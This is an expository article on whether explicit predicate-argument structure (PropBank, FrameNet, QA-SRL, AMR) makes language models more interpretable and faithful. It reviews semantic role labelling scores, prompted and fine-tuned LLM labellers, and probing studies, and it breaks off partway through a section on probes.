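# Does explicit predicate-argument structure make language models more interpretable and faithful?

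## What are predicate-argument structure, interpretability and faithfulness?

Predicate-argument structure is a record of who did what to whom in a sentence. The predicate is the word that names an event or state, usually a verb. The arguments are the phrases that name the participants in the event or its circumstances. Each argument also has a semantic role, or thematic role, such as agent, patient, recipient or instrument. The idea is far older than computing. Jurafsky and Martin (2023), in *Semantic Role Labeling*, begin their textbook account with Pāṇini, who wrote a grammar of Sanskrit sometime between the seventh and fourth centuries BCE.

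A language model is a program that learns from large amounts of text to predict missing or upcoming words. It can often answer questions about who did what without being given a list of agents and patients, and it is hard to say how. Some researchers argue that people need predicate-argument structure to be written out explicitly, where a person or another program can inspect it, in order to understand models, control them and rely on what they write. Others answer that models already carry such structure, or that adding it changes little. It is hard to judge between these views partly because "faithful" has at least four meanings in this debate, and evidence for one is easily mistaken for evidence for another.

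### One sentence, its passive and its reversal

In the sentence *The nurse gave the doctor the file*, the predicate is *gave*. In the most widely used notation, the nurse is ARG0 (the giver), the file is ARG1 (the thing given) and the doctor is ARG2 (the recipient). Two small changes to the sentence show that these roles are distinct from word order.

| Sentence | ARG0 (giver) | ARG1 (thing given) | ARG2 (receiver) |
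|---|---|---|---|
| Original: *The nurse gave the doctor the file.* | the nurse | the file | the doctor |
| Passive: *The doctor was given the file by the nurse.* | by the nurse | the file | the doctor |
| Reversal: *The doctor gave the nurse the file.* | the doctor | the file | the nurse |

The passive reorders the phrases but keeps every role. The reversal uses the same words in the same grammatical pattern but swaps giver and receiver. A system that relies on surface form will wrongly rate the original as closer to its reversal than to its passive.

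Word order is still a good guide in English, which makes the shortcut tempting. Palmer, Gildea and Kingsbury (2005), in *The Proposition Bank*, counted roles in newspaper text, excluding passives. They found that 96.9% of ARG0s were grammatical subjects, but only 79.0% of subjects were ARG0s. In *The window broke*, for instance, the subject is the thing broken, which is the object in *John broke the window*. So a system could do quite well on ordinary text by treating every subject as the agent, and only sentences like the passive would reveal the mistake.

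### Five ways to write roles down

The numbered labels come from the Proposition Bank (PropBank), which Palmer and colleagues built by adding roles to *Wall Street Journal* articles that already had hand-checked syntax trees. Because it is difficult to define one set of roles that fits every verb, they numbered the roles separately for each main sense of each verb, producing some 4,500 sets of roles for over 3,300 verbs. PropBank's *Predicate* page for *give* lists a giver (ARG0), a thing given (ARG1) and a receiver (ARG2). Across verbs, ARG0 is roughly the agent and ARG1 roughly the patient or "theme", the thing that moves or changes. The higher numbers have no constant meaning. ARG2 is the receiver for *give*, the instrument for *kick* and the person something is accepted from for *accept*. Circumstances get ARGM labels that work for any verb, such as ARGM-TMP for *on Monday* or ARGM-LOC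 for *in the ward*. People can apply the scheme fairly consistently. *Adjudicating LLMs as PropBank Annotators* (Bonn, Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues, 2024) cites a figure of 84.8% for how often two annotators' analyses of an English verb match in every detail.

FrameNet starts from situations instead of verbs. It defines a frame as a schematic picture of a situation with its participants and props, and each frame has its own named roles. In the Giving frame, the nurse is the Donor, the file is the Theme and the doctor is the Recipient. These roles support inferences about the situation. According to PreMOn's *Giving* entry, the Donor has the Theme before the transfer and the Recipient has it afterwards. The verbs *buy* and *sell* best show how FrameNet differs from PropBank. If Chuck buys a car from Jerry, then Jerry sells a car to Chuck, and FrameNet labels Chuck the Buyer both times.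 PropBank makes him ARG0 of *buy* and ARG2 of *sell*. Palmer and colleagues acknowledge that a reader of PropBank labels needs a further inference to work out who ends up with the car, but add that FrameNet does not show that the subject is an agent in both sentences.

Under both schemes, a participant either has a role or lacks it. The linguist David Dowty doubted this, and proposed in 1991 that agent and patient are sets of properties, and that a participant can have more or fewer of them. A typical agent acts on purpose, is aware of what is happening and causes a change in something else, while a typical patient undergoes the change. The nurse has all the agent properties and the file fits the patient role fairly well, but the doctor is harder to classify, because receiving takes awareness and yet the doctor starts nothing. PropBank's ARG0 and ARG1 stand for Dowty's two "proto-roles".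 The experiments in *Thematic role properties of subjects and objects* (2006) give these roles some support, since ordinary readers rated the subjects of transitive sentences as more agent-like than the objects, and the objects as more patient-like.

Question-answer semantic role labelling (QA-SRL) replaces role names with simple questions about the verb, which an annotator writes and answers with phrases from the sentence. For example, the answer to *Who gave something?* is "the nurse", the answer to *What did someone give?* is "the file", and the answer to *Who did someone give something to?* is "the doctor". Annotators need no linguistic training, but two of them may word a question differently, and a program then has to match the questions that are about the same role.

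Abstract Meaning Representation (AMR) turns a whole sentence into one graph, with verb senses and numbered roles taken largely from PropBank. The original sentence becomes a node for *give* with arrows labelled ARG0, ARG1 and ARG2 to nodes for nurse, file and doctor. Its passive has the same graph. The graph form matters more in longer sentences such as *The nurse wanted to give the doctor the file*, where two arrows point to one nurse node because the nurse does the wanting and would also do the giving.

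### Scoring, and what the roles leave out

Semantic role labelling (SRL) produces such analyses automatically. In the PropBank version, a labeller finds the predicate, chooses the verb's sense, finds the arguments and names their roles, and a mistake in one step can cause mistakes in later ones. In the usual scoring, an argument counts as correct only if the labeller gets both its words and its role right (Jindal, Rademaker and colleagues, 2022, *PriMeSRL-Eval*). Precision (P) is the share of the labeller's arguments that are correct, recall (R) is the share of the true arguments that it found, and F1 is their harmonic mean, 2PR/(P + R).

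Suppose a labeller marks *the nurse* as ARG0 and *the doctor* as ARG1 in the original sentence, and misses the file. One of its two arguments is right, so precision is 1/2. It found one of the three true arguments, so recall is 1/3. F1 is 2 × (1/2 × 1/3) ÷ (1/2 + 1/3), or 0.40. A labeller that returned only *the nurse* as ARG0 would have perfect precision but an F1 of just 0.50, because the harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall. The basic labeller in *Revisiting Semantic Role Labeling* (Youm, Jones and Dorr, 2026) has a precision of 85.98%, a recall of 86.32% and an F1 of 86.15%.

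An F1 score can still overstate a labeller's accuracy. Jindal and colleagues describe a hypothetical labeller that mistakes the verb in *Yesterday, John bought a car* for *bought out*. Two standard scoring programs would mark all three arguments correct, even though ARG0 and ARG1 now belong to a different event. Their proposed stricter measure would mark only *yesterday* correct, because its role does not depend on the verb. One of the older programs would even accept *sell* in place of *buy* as the predicate, because it compared only the verbs' sense numbers, which were both 01.

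A labeller could score perfectly and still miss part of a sentence's meaning. Palmer and colleagues deliberately left out quantification, coreference (which phrases refer to the same person or thing) and the structure of discourse. In *Every nurse gave a doctor a file*, the labels don't show whether a single doctor got all the files. *The nurse may have given the doctor the file* has the same three roles as the original, and PropBank tags words like *may* and *not* without marking how much of the sentence they affect. If the next sentence is *She had found it in the corridor*, PropBank marks *she* as the finder but doesn't link her to the nurse. AMR does somewhat better, since it marks negation and possibility in the graph, but it also leaves out the scope of quantifiers, and a standard AMR graph covers only one sentence. These gaps limit how much explicit roles could help make a model accurate.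 For example, a summary that changes *may have given* to *gave* is wrong even though every participant has the right role.

### Inside a language model

Most current language models are transformers, which process text through a stack of layers. The model splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a long list of numbers, called a hidden state, for each token at each layer. Attention heads carry information between positions in the text, so the hidden state at *doctor* can reflect that *gave* comes before it. Because the numbers are unlabelled, researchers study what they encode by training a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict from a hidden state, say, whether the token belongs to an ARG0 or an ARG2. A probe that succeeds on new sentences shows that the hidden states contain information that distinguishes the two roles, but not that the model uses it.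 Aljaafari, Carvalho and Freitas (2025) stress this limit in *Emergence and Localisation of Semantic Role Circuits in LLMs*. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to interfere with the model, for example by ablation, which means switching off one part and seeing what changes.

Interpretability is the degree to which people can understand how a model gets from its input to its output. Controllability is the degree to which they can deliberately change a chosen feature of the output without changing the rest, for example by making the nurse the receiver while keeping the file. These are working definitions, since researchers use both words loosely. Youm and colleagues argue that explicit predicate-argument structure remains indispensable, partly for interpretability, controllability and faithfulness, but they don't define these terms in their main text. People can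 control a model without understanding it, since they often find prompts that work without knowing why. *Formal Semantic Control over Language Models* (2026) aims for both control and understanding, with models that learn a structure annotated with roles, so that the same roles help people read and adjust the model's internal representations.

### Four meanings of "faithful"

Suppose someone shows a model the original sentence and asks who has the file now. The model answers "the doctor" and explains that the doctor is the recipient of the giving. Most people would accept that explanation. But if the model actually got its answer by naming the last person mentioned, the explanation is plausible without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately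 it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's prediction. This second property is **explanation faithfulness**. If the model had replied that it names the last person mentioned, its explanation would have been faithful but less convincing.

Jacovi and Goldberg think the confusion is dangerous, for example when a judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation that misdescribes how the model reached it. They also conclude that human ratings cannot measure faithfulness, because raters do not know how the model reasons. If they did, they would not need the explanation. Nor does an explanation's usefulness show that it is faithful. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the better-looking explanations accompany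 the correct answers, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

Jacovi and Goldberg make two more points that apply directly to semantic roles. First, the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" needs testing like any other. Printing role labels beside an answer doesn't show that the model used the labels to produce the answer. Second, faithfulness is a matter of degree. An explanation always simplifies, so it will fail on some input, and Jacovi and Goldberg prefer to ask whether it is faithful enough for a given model, task or kind of input.

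*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary from one task or model to another. One common test deletes the words that the explanation picks out as important and checks whether the answer changes. Experiments do show a gap between plausibility and faithfulness, however. For non-English inputs, *Lost in Interpretation* (2026) compared explanations in English with explanations in the input's language. The models' accuracy differed by no more than 0.01, but plausibility and faithfulness traded off against each other, most clearly in Qwen2.5-7B.

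**Source faithfulness**, also called factual consistency, concerns what a model writes rather than how it reasons. A text is faithful to its source if it says only what the source supports. A summary of the original sentence that reads *The doctor gave the nurse the file* is unfaithful, although every word comes from the source. A summary that adds *on Monday* is also unfaithful, even if the day is correct.

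**Semantic faithfulness** means that a model's answers change when, and only when, the relevant meaning of the input changes. Chaturvedi, Saha and colleagues (2022) introduced the term and defined it formally in *Analyzing Semantic Faithfulness of Language Models via Input Intervention on Question Answering*. In one of their examples, a text mentions a blue car in front of a red house, and the question is whether the car was red. A model that ignores predicate-argument structure may answer yes because the word *red* occurs in the text.

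In research on the insides of models, **circuit faithfulness** is how much of the full model's performance a circuit reproduces by itself. A circuit is a small set of components, such as attention heads, and the connections between them, that researchers believe carries out one task. Aljaafari and colleagues measure circuit faithfulness for semantic roles. If the full model picks the right next word for 90 of 100 prompts, the circuit alone for 81, and the model with everything switched off for none, the circuit's faithfulness is 0.9.

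A single system can have some of these properties and lack others. The model that names the last person mentioned answers "the doctor" on the original sentence, which the source supports, so that answer is source-faithful. On the reversal it correctly answers "the nurse". On the passive it also answers "the nurse", which is wrong because the passive has the same meaning as the original, so the model is not semantically faithful. Its explanation in terms of recipients is also unfaithful, because it actually follows the last-person rule. Yet a researcher could find a circuit that reproduces that rule perfectly, and the circuit would have a faithfulness of 1. Conversely, a model might handle all three sentences correctly and still give a false explanation of how it did so.

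### Where explicit structure can enter

Researchers can read the structure out of a model by asking it to label the roles in a sentence or by training a probe on its hidden states. They can also add role labels to the input or build them into the model's training, hoping it will then treat the original sentence and its passive alike. To steer what the model writes, they can fix the nurse as ARG0 and the doctor as ARG2 and ask for new wording, or swap the two, expecting the output to reverse who gives and who receives. A separate program can also extract the roles from both source and summary and flag the summary if it has made the doctor the giver.

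Success in one of these places does not guarantee success in the others. A checking program needs a good labeller but no access to the model's internals, so it could catch many errors without making the model any easier to interpret. A probe could find roles in every hidden state of a model that keeps naming the last person mentioned, whatever their role.

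## Why is explicit structure said to be needed, and can it be extracted reliably?

Youm and colleagues wrote in May 2026 that explicit structure "remains indispensable for faithfulness, controllability, cross-lingual transfer, and interpretability", even though language models now write fluently. Cross-lingual transfer here means carrying role labels over from a sentence in one language to its translation in another. Calling role labels indispensable is a particularly strong claim, because it means that nothing else can replace them, including what a model has already learned about who did what to whom. That is much harder to show than that the labels are useful.

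They don't set out their reasoning step by step, but it seems to be roughly this:

1. Language models leave semantic roles implicit in their hidden states.
2. People cannot easily inspect or constrain roles in that form.
3. People can inspect and constrain roles that a program writes out as labels.
4. So if a system's behaviour depends on explicit labels, people can read, steer and check that behaviour more easily.

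The argument is most convincing when a system uses the labels to produce its output. Suppose a hospital program turns staff notes into records of who handed over which file. It labels the roles first, then fills in the record from those labels alone. If a record names the wrong giver, a supervisor can check the labels, see that the doctor was wrongly marked as ARG0, the giver, and correct the label.

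Explicit labels also make it possible to enforce rules. For example, PropBank does not allow two separate ARG0s for one verb, a rule that can't be applied directly to a list of unlabelled numbers. Youm and colleagues wrote an error analyser that looks for repeated roles. When their labeller split *temperament through study and practice* into two ARG0s, the analyser rejoined them.

### The case against

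The hospital program is easy to understand because its records come only from the labels. A labeller that only runs alongside a language model describes the sentence, not the model, so it could correctly mark the doctor as the recipient every time while the model kept naming the last person mentioned. This objection doesn't apply to SRL-based consistency scores, which only check what the model wrote.

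When a system relies on predicate-argument labels, mistakes in the labels can cause mistakes in its answers. Jindal and colleagues give the example of a company that bought $2.4 billion in Fannie Mae bonds. If the labeller identifies the verb as *sell*, a question-answering program that relies on the labels finds no answer to the question of who bought the bonds. If the labeller identifies it as *buy out*, the program wrongly answers that the company bought the bonds completely. A model that used the sentence directly might have avoided both errors. Real labellers make similar mistakes. For example, a leading labeller of 2021 chose the verb *soothe* in a sentence about a man whose walk and fears had overheated him.

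Fixed labels also leave out some meaning, including the scope of words like *every* and *not*, and some arguments are hardly participants. *On the Role of Semantic Proto-roles in Semantic Analysis* (Spaulding, Ahmed and Martin, 2025) mentions a sentence in which retail sales grew 0.5%. PropBank labels the amount ARG2, but the question of whether a participant acted on purpose doesn't apply to an amount.

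A system can keep the original text alongside the labels. This would recover much of the lost information, but it weakens the argument for interpretability, because the labels alone would no longer show what the model did with the sentence. Someone would still have to test whether the model uses them. Restricting the model to the labels makes the system easier to follow, but it then inherits their errors and gaps.

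### The works cited for the claim

Youm and colleagues cite several earlier works to support their claim, some much more relevant than others. They cite *LLMs Can Also Do Well!* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) to show that language models need a lot of "structural scaffolding" to label roles competitively. From this, they infer that structured representations do not reliably emerge when a model simply generates text.

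Li and colleagues used scaffolding. Their system prompts a language model to mark the verbs in a sentence and then tag each verb's arguments. It adds descriptions of the possible verbs and roles from PropBank's files to the prompt, and has the model check and correct its own output. On CoNLL-2012, a standard test set with PropBank roles, Llama-3-8B scored an F1 of only 6.88 with this scaffolding. After further training on labelled sentences (fine-tuning), the same model scored 85.61 with the same scaffolding.

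Fine-tuning therefore raised scores much more than the scaffolding did. When Li and colleagues fine-tuned a model without any of the scaffolding, F1 fell by eight or nine points, from 88.31 to 80.39 on one dataset and from 86.78 to 77.34 on another. Both datasets appear to be Chinese, although they label one of them English. With the scaffolding but before fine-tuning, the scores on the two Chinese datasets had been 3.39 and 1.88.

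Bonn and colleagues are a better fit. They found that GPT-4 was a poor PropBank annotator, the result Youm and colleagues cite, and they call resources such as PropBank essential because these help researchers test models and could help improve them. They did not measure whether role labels make a model easier to understand.

The source cited for models' trouble with new domains and languages is a 2022 paper by Wu and colleagues on labelling roles in conversations across languages. It predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about the models people use now.

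On interpretability, Youm and colleagues refer to "comparative analyses" that favour models which preserve predicate-argument boundaries over purely end-to-end language models. They cite two works, both about building role labellers. Zhang and colleagues (2022) look for hidden tree structures inside arguments, and Li and colleagues use the resulting labeller as an ordinary baseline. *Semantic Role Labeling as Syntactic Dependency Parsing* (Shi, Malioutov and İrsoy, 2020), which Youm and colleagues' reference list attributes to Shi and Lin, finds that three common syntactic patterns cover over 98% of the role annotations in its English and Chinese data, and uses this to turn role labelling into a form of syntactic parsing. Its abstract reports competitive accuracy and mentions neither interpretability nor large language models. If anything, the 98% figure suggests that a model with a good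 grasp of syntax already has much of what it needs to find arguments.

The last citation, to a survey of semantic role labelling by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), is for the observation that interest in structured semantics has revived. Renewed interest among researchers would not be evidence that models need the structure.

The cited work offers fair evidence that language models often label roles badly when researchers only prompt them, but little evidence that explicit roles make models more interpretable.

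### What the 2026 experiments measured

Most of the experiments by Youm and colleagues are about labelling roles quickly. Many researchers had relied on the labeller in AllenNLP, a software library that went into maintenance mode in December 2022. That labeller uses BERT, a fairly small language model trained to fill in missing words, and processes the whole sentence again for each verb. Youm and colleagues' version processes the sentence once and reuses the result for all its verbs. On 11,289 test sentences it took 1.36 minutes, compared with 13.18 for AllenNLP, and its F1 was only slightly lower, at 86.15 against 86.72. Replacing BERT with the later model DeBERTa raised F1 to 87.49 but increased the time to 7.57 minutes. The nearly tenfold speedup therefore applies only to the least accurate version, and the most accurate one is less than twice as fast as AllenNLP.

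Youm and colleagues applied the error analyser to 18,539 tokens that AllenNLP had labelled correctly and their own system had not. It could repair only 498 of them, or less than 3%, and 92% fell into none of its categories. Although people can read the labels, they can't see why the labeller, which is itself a neural network, produced them.

One experiment does use a recent large language model. Youm and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model OpenAI released in 2025, label the CoNLL-2012 sentences without worked examples. They then added hints from a dependency parse, an analysis of which words in a sentence depend on which others. The hints marked phrases the model should keep whole. According to their table, F1 rose from 42.17 to 44.30. The first figure looks like a mistake, because the precision and recall printed beside it, 46.58 and 35.58, give an F1 of about 40.3. The real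 gain may therefore have been four points instead of two.

Either way, they attribute the gain to better phrase boundaries rather than better choices of role. In a sentence about fruit with a little black showing through its red skin, the model at first marked only *Fruit* as ARG0. With the syntactic hints, it marked the whole phrase. The experiment suggests that syntax can help a model label roles, but it doesn't test whether those roles help a model with anything else.

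Youm and colleagues compare these scores with the 6.88 that Li and colleagues reported for Llama-3-8B without fine-tuning. The comparison is hard to interpret because gpt-oss-120b is about fifteen times as large. It also omits the 85.61 that Llama-3-8B reached after fine-tuning.

Youm and colleagues illustrate cross-lingual transfer with a single phrase, *after the October 1987 crash*, and its French translation. An older system tagged *after* incorrectly and carried the error over to the French *après*, while their system tags both correctly. They give no accuracy scores for the transferred labels. None of their experiments measure explanation faithfulness or source faithfulness, or compare how well people can understand or control a model with and without role labels.

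### Prompted models

The case for a separate labeller is stronger if language models can't extract roles by themselves. The simplest way to test this is to prompt them, without changing the model, using either instructions alone (zero-shot) or instructions with some worked examples (few-shot).

*Potential and Limitations of LLMs in Capturing Structured Semantics* (Cheng, Yan and colleagues, 2024), an early study, asked ChatGPT to choose a verb's sense from a list, then gave it descriptions of that sense's roles and asked it to find the arguments. On newspaper text, ChatGPT scored an F1 of 22.13 with no examples and 40.42 with three, and further examples did not help. It did much better on the most common roles, with an F1 of almost 60 for ARG0 and ARG1, but scored only 12.21 for direction.

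Cheng and colleagues also gave 20 items to five university students with no training in role labelling, using the same instructions and examples that the model had received. The students scored 70.10, against 48.48 for ChatGPT. They presumably understood who did what in most of the sentences, so they probably lost many of their points because they didn't know PropBank's conventions. A model's low score could therefore mean that it misunderstood the sentence, or just that it labelled the sentence differently from an expert.

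Bonn and colleagues reduced this ambiguity by choosing sentences in which the subject is not always the agent. They tested GPT-4 on 35 sentences with seven verbs. Some sentences were transitive, some were intransitive, such as one about a chair breaking, and the rest were in the middle voice, where the thing acted on becomes the subject, as in *the cards deal smoothly*. In the most favourable set-up, where the prompt contained three worked examples and the list of roles for the correct verb sense, GPT-4 got all the numbered arguments right in 48.6% of the sentences. It succeeded on 12 of the 14 transitive sentences but only 5 of the other 21.

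This looks like the shortcut of treating every subject as the agent. The worked examples may have encouraged it. Without them, GPT-4 correctly labeled *the fine floss* as the ARG1 of *breaks*, but after seeing examples in which most subjects were ARG0, it changed the label to ARG0. The study is small, though. Human annotators agree about 88% of the time on a similar measure, but comparing GPT-4 with them is not quite fair because they added their labels to ready-made syntax trees, which GPT-4 did not have.

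Spaulding and colleagues tested GPT-4o on a far larger scale. In one set-up, they gave the model the verb, its sense, descriptions of its roles and the exact phrases to label, so it only had to match phrases to roles. It labelled 93.6% of 44,609 numbered arguments correctly. In another set-up, it had to find the verb, the sense and the phrases itself, and an answer counted only if every step was correct. Its accuracy was then below 25%. GPT-4o was therefore good at assigning roles once it had been given the phrases, but it lost most of its accuracy in the earlier steps. The 93.6% figure may be somewhat inflated, since the model could have seen the test sentences and their labels during training.

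Even then, GPT-4o had some trouble with subjects that were not agents. In *They would break*, where *They* refers to wineskins, it labelled *They* as ARG0. It corrected this mistake when Spaulding and colleagues also asked it about Dowty's agent and patient properties, such as acting on purpose or changing state. But the extra questions lowered its overall accuracy by two to five points when it labelled all of a verb's arguments together. Some smaller models benefited from the questions.

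GPT-4o's role labels mostly agreed with its answers about properties. Of the participants that it said had caused the event, it labelled 90.5% as ARG0. Spaulding and colleagues take this as evidence that the model has a consistent picture of event roles that resembles Dowty's theory. But having the model write out this extra analysis often didn't reveal the source of its errors. Of 100 arguments with the wrong role, 44 had no wrong property.

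Language models don't do well on QA-SRL, which uses ordinary questions instead of role labels. This suggests that unfamiliar labels aren't the main obstacle. *Are LLMs Good for Semantic Role Labeling via Question Answering?* (Raghav and Jana, 2025) tested five models. The best, Gemini 2.0 Flash, had an F1 of 0.50 without examples and 0.57 with three. Human annotators give exactly the same answer 83.1% of the time, and a specialised parser from 2018 had an accuracy of 77.6%.

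Part of the gap comes from strict scoring. Answers had to match word for word, so a model that answered *question* got no credit when the expected answer was *a question*. Raghav and Jana looked at 100 wrong answers and found that 44 had imprecise boundaries and another 16 were in the wrong format. The other 40 were more serious. For instance, given a sentence about an area that develops bare spots, a model was asked what develops something and answered *bare spots*. It confused the roles, and changing the notation would not fix that.

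Results also vary greatly with the prompt. In *Can LLMs Extract Frame-Semantic Arguments?*, Devasier, Mediratta and Li (2025) asked GPT-4o-mini to find the arguments of FrameNet frames. Its F1 was 47.1 when it listed them in a simple data format, but 34.2 when it had to insert tags into the sentence. With instructions written by GPT-4o, it fell to 22.5. The choice of examples can matter even more. Cheng and colleagues got an F1 of 38.58 from ChatGPT on CoNLL-2012 with three randomly chosen examples. Li and colleagues cite another study in which ChatGPT scored 82.80 when shown labelled sentences similar to the one it had to label.

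A single score from prompting is therefore weak evidence about what a model can do. All the models in these studies also date from 2025 or earlier, and stronger ones have appeared since.

### Fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning changes the results. The table shows F1 scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, from studies that report results with and without fine-tuning. Only the Llama rows compare the same model before and after fine-tuning.

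| Study | Task | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | PropBank roles, model finds the verbs | Llama-3-8B: 6.88 | Llama-3-8B: 85.61 |
| Li and colleagues | PropBank roles, verbs already marked | Llama-3-8B: 18.91 | Llama-3-8B: 88.12 |
| Youm and colleagues | PropBank roles | gpt-oss-120b, finds the verbs: 44.30 | DeBERTa, verbs already marked: 87.49 |
| Devasier and colleagues | FrameNet arguments, frame already given | GPT-4o: 59.2 | Qwen2.5-72B: 79.4 |

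Fine-tuning matters much more than model size. In the FrameNet study, a fine-tuned Qwen model with half a billion parameters had an F1 of 0.699, well above the 0.592 of a prompted GPT-4o. A fraction of the training data is enough to make a difference. When Devasier and colleagues fine-tuned Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, its F1 was 0.508 with 1% of the training set, 0.746 with a quarter of it and 0.785 with all of it. One possible explanation is that the model could already tell the roles apart and mainly had to learn FrameNet's names for them. But the training set contains more than 19,000 labelled frames, so even a quarter of it might be enough to teach a model something new.

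The fine-tuned models were less reliable on data unlike their training data. Phi-4's F1 fell to a still respectable 0.708 when a whole frame was missing from the training data, and to 0.515 when the role was new. On a separate collection of sentences with slang and poor grammar, it was 0.533, lower than the 0.570 of SEMAFOR, one of the first frame-semantic parsers. Devasier and colleagues suspect that some of the reference labels in that collection are wrong, so the true score may be higher. The result for new roles adds to the worry about fixed label sets, because the prompt included FrameNet's written definitions of the roles, but the model evidently needed labelled examples as well.

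For someone who just needs role labels, for example to compare a summary with its source, the relevant scores are those of fine-tuned models, which are high on familiar kinds of text. GPT-4o's 93.6% accuracy when the phrases are marked, and the rapid gains from fine-tuning, suggest that much of the difficulty for prompted models lies in finding exact phrases and following a particular scheme's conventions. Their low scores therefore don't necessarily show that language models lack a reliable grasp of roles. The labellers that Youm and colleagues recommend are themselves fine-tuned language models, so their contrast between structured labelling and language models is largely between trained and untrained labellers.

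A good fine-tuned labeller does not by itself make explanations faithful. Fine-tuning changes the model, so the labels come from a different model than the one people wanted to explain. Prompting leaves the model unchanged, but a model that labels a sentence's roles correctly when asked may still not use those roles when it answers another question.

### From single arguments to whole sentences

Anyone who relies on the labels usually needs all the arguments of a verb to be right, and a system with an F1 of 87 can often get at least one wrong. Suppose each argument is right with probability 0.87 and errors are independent. For a verb with three arguments, such as *gave* in the nurse's sentence, all three would be right about 66% of the time (0.87³). The test sentences of Youm and colleagues average nearly three verbs each. In a sentence with three verbs and three arguments for each, all nine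 arguments would be right only about 29% of the time.

These numbers are rough. F1 is not exactly a probability, since it also counts arguments that the labeller invented, and errors aren't independent. If the labeller gets a verb's sense wrong, it can get several roles wrong too. Such clustering leaves more verbs and sentences error-free, so the true shares of fully correct verbs and sentences are probably higher than 66% and 29%.

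Scores also fall on unfamiliar text. Jindal and colleagues rescored four labellers with a stricter measure, which gives no credit for a numbered argument if the verb's sense is wrong. This lowered F1 for arguments by two or three points on the kind of text the labellers had trained on, and by six to nine points on other text, where the best labeller scored 76.9. If each argument independently had a 0.77 probability of being right, a labeller would get all three arguments of a verb right about 46% of the time.

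How much this matters depends on the use. An editor who uses role labels to find suspicious sentences in a summary can read each one and dismiss the false alarms, though she will miss some real errors. The hospital program fills in its records from the labels alone, without this check. With the first set of figures, it would get about a third of its three-participant handovers at least partly wrong, even if every step after the labelling made no errors.

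## Can probes find semantic roles inside a language model?

Even a perfect labeller would describe only the sentence, so researchers who want to know whether a language model represents the nurse as the giver have to examine the model's hidden states. They usually start with a probe.

### How a probing experiment works

A typical experiment on semantic roles has five steps:

1. Collect sentences whose roles people have already labelled, such as those in PropBank.
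2. Run the sentences through the language model and save the hidden states. The model stays frozen, which means that its weights (the numbers it learned in training) don't change.
3. Train the probe to predict roles from the saved states. Given the states at *gave* and *the doctor*, for example, it should answer ARG2.
4. Test the probe on new sentences.
5. Repeat the experiment with hidden states that should lack the information, such as those of an untrained model, and compare the scores.

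A high score in step 4 shows that a probe can predict roles from the hidden states. Without step 5, it doesn't show that the score is due to what the language model has learned. The words alone provide a lot of information about roles, since a nurse is more likely than a file to be an agent, and the probe may have learned the rest from its own training examples. Even passing step 5 doesn't show that the model uses the information.

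A low score is also inconclusive, because the information may be in a form the probe can't extract or in a part of the model that nobody checked. For this reason, *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) looked for roles in whole hidden states, small subsets of hidden units, and attention heads.

### How much of the score comes from the probe?

A powerful enough probe can learn almost any task if the hidden states preserve the words. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this with a control task. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random label and kept it the same in every sentence, so *nurse* might always have label 17. Because the labels are random, the probe has to recognise each word and memorise its label. Hewitt and Liang defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

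Their real tasks were grammatical, not semantic. The table shows how well three probes predicted parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, a 2018 language model.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The three probes are similarly accurate on the real task, naming parts of speech. But the largest could memorise random labels almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. This is why many researchers prefer linear probes, which can only add up weighted values from the hidden state.

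Comparison with an untrained model is a different safeguard, but it can understate what training added. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that received the same word vectors, but selectivity was 31.4 for the trained layer and 20.6 for the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang suggest that words are easier to recognise in the untrained network's states, so the probe could rely on word identity there but had to rely more on what ELMo had learned about context in the trained layer.

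*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises control tasks as unlike real language. In English, *love* can be a noun or a verb, but a control task gives it only one label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that scored 74.48% on a control task. It was the least selective of the probes compared by Hewitt and Liang's measure, but another test in the same paper suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how compactly the labels can be encoded using the hidden states, which accounts for the effort of learning. Still, the interpretability survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) presents selectivity as the solution to overly powerful probes.

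The main studies of semantic roles have relied on other comparisons, mostly with untrained models and with word vectors that contain no context.

### The first role probes

*What do you learn from context?* (Tenney, Xia and colleagues, 2019) introduced "edge probing". The probe's only input is the model's hidden states at the predicate and at one argument, and it predicts that argument's role. In *Mary pushed John*, it takes the states at *pushed* and *Mary* and should predict ARG0. Any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must already be in those two states. The probe is also given the exact phrases, so its task is much easier than that of a labeller that has to find them.

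The table compares F1 scores for BERT-large with those of a probe given only the model's context-free word vectors. The last two rows come from two datasets about Dowty's agent and patient properties, such as awareness.

| What the probe predicts | Words alone | With context | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| All PropBank roles | 76.5 | 92.3 | 15.8 |
| Numbered roles (ARG0, ARG1 and so on) | 76.3 | 94.6 | 18.3 |
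| Modifiers (cause, purpose and so on) | 76.9 | 86.9 | 10.0 |
| Agent and patient properties, first dataset | 79.6 | 85.8 | 6.2 |
| Agent and patient properties, second dataset | 81.6 | 84.1 | 2.5 |

Context clearly helped, and the network's design explains only part of the improvement. Tenney and colleagues tested this by giving ELMo random weights above its word vectors. Averaged over all their tasks, the learned weights accounted for more than 70% of ELMo's improvement over the word vectors alone.

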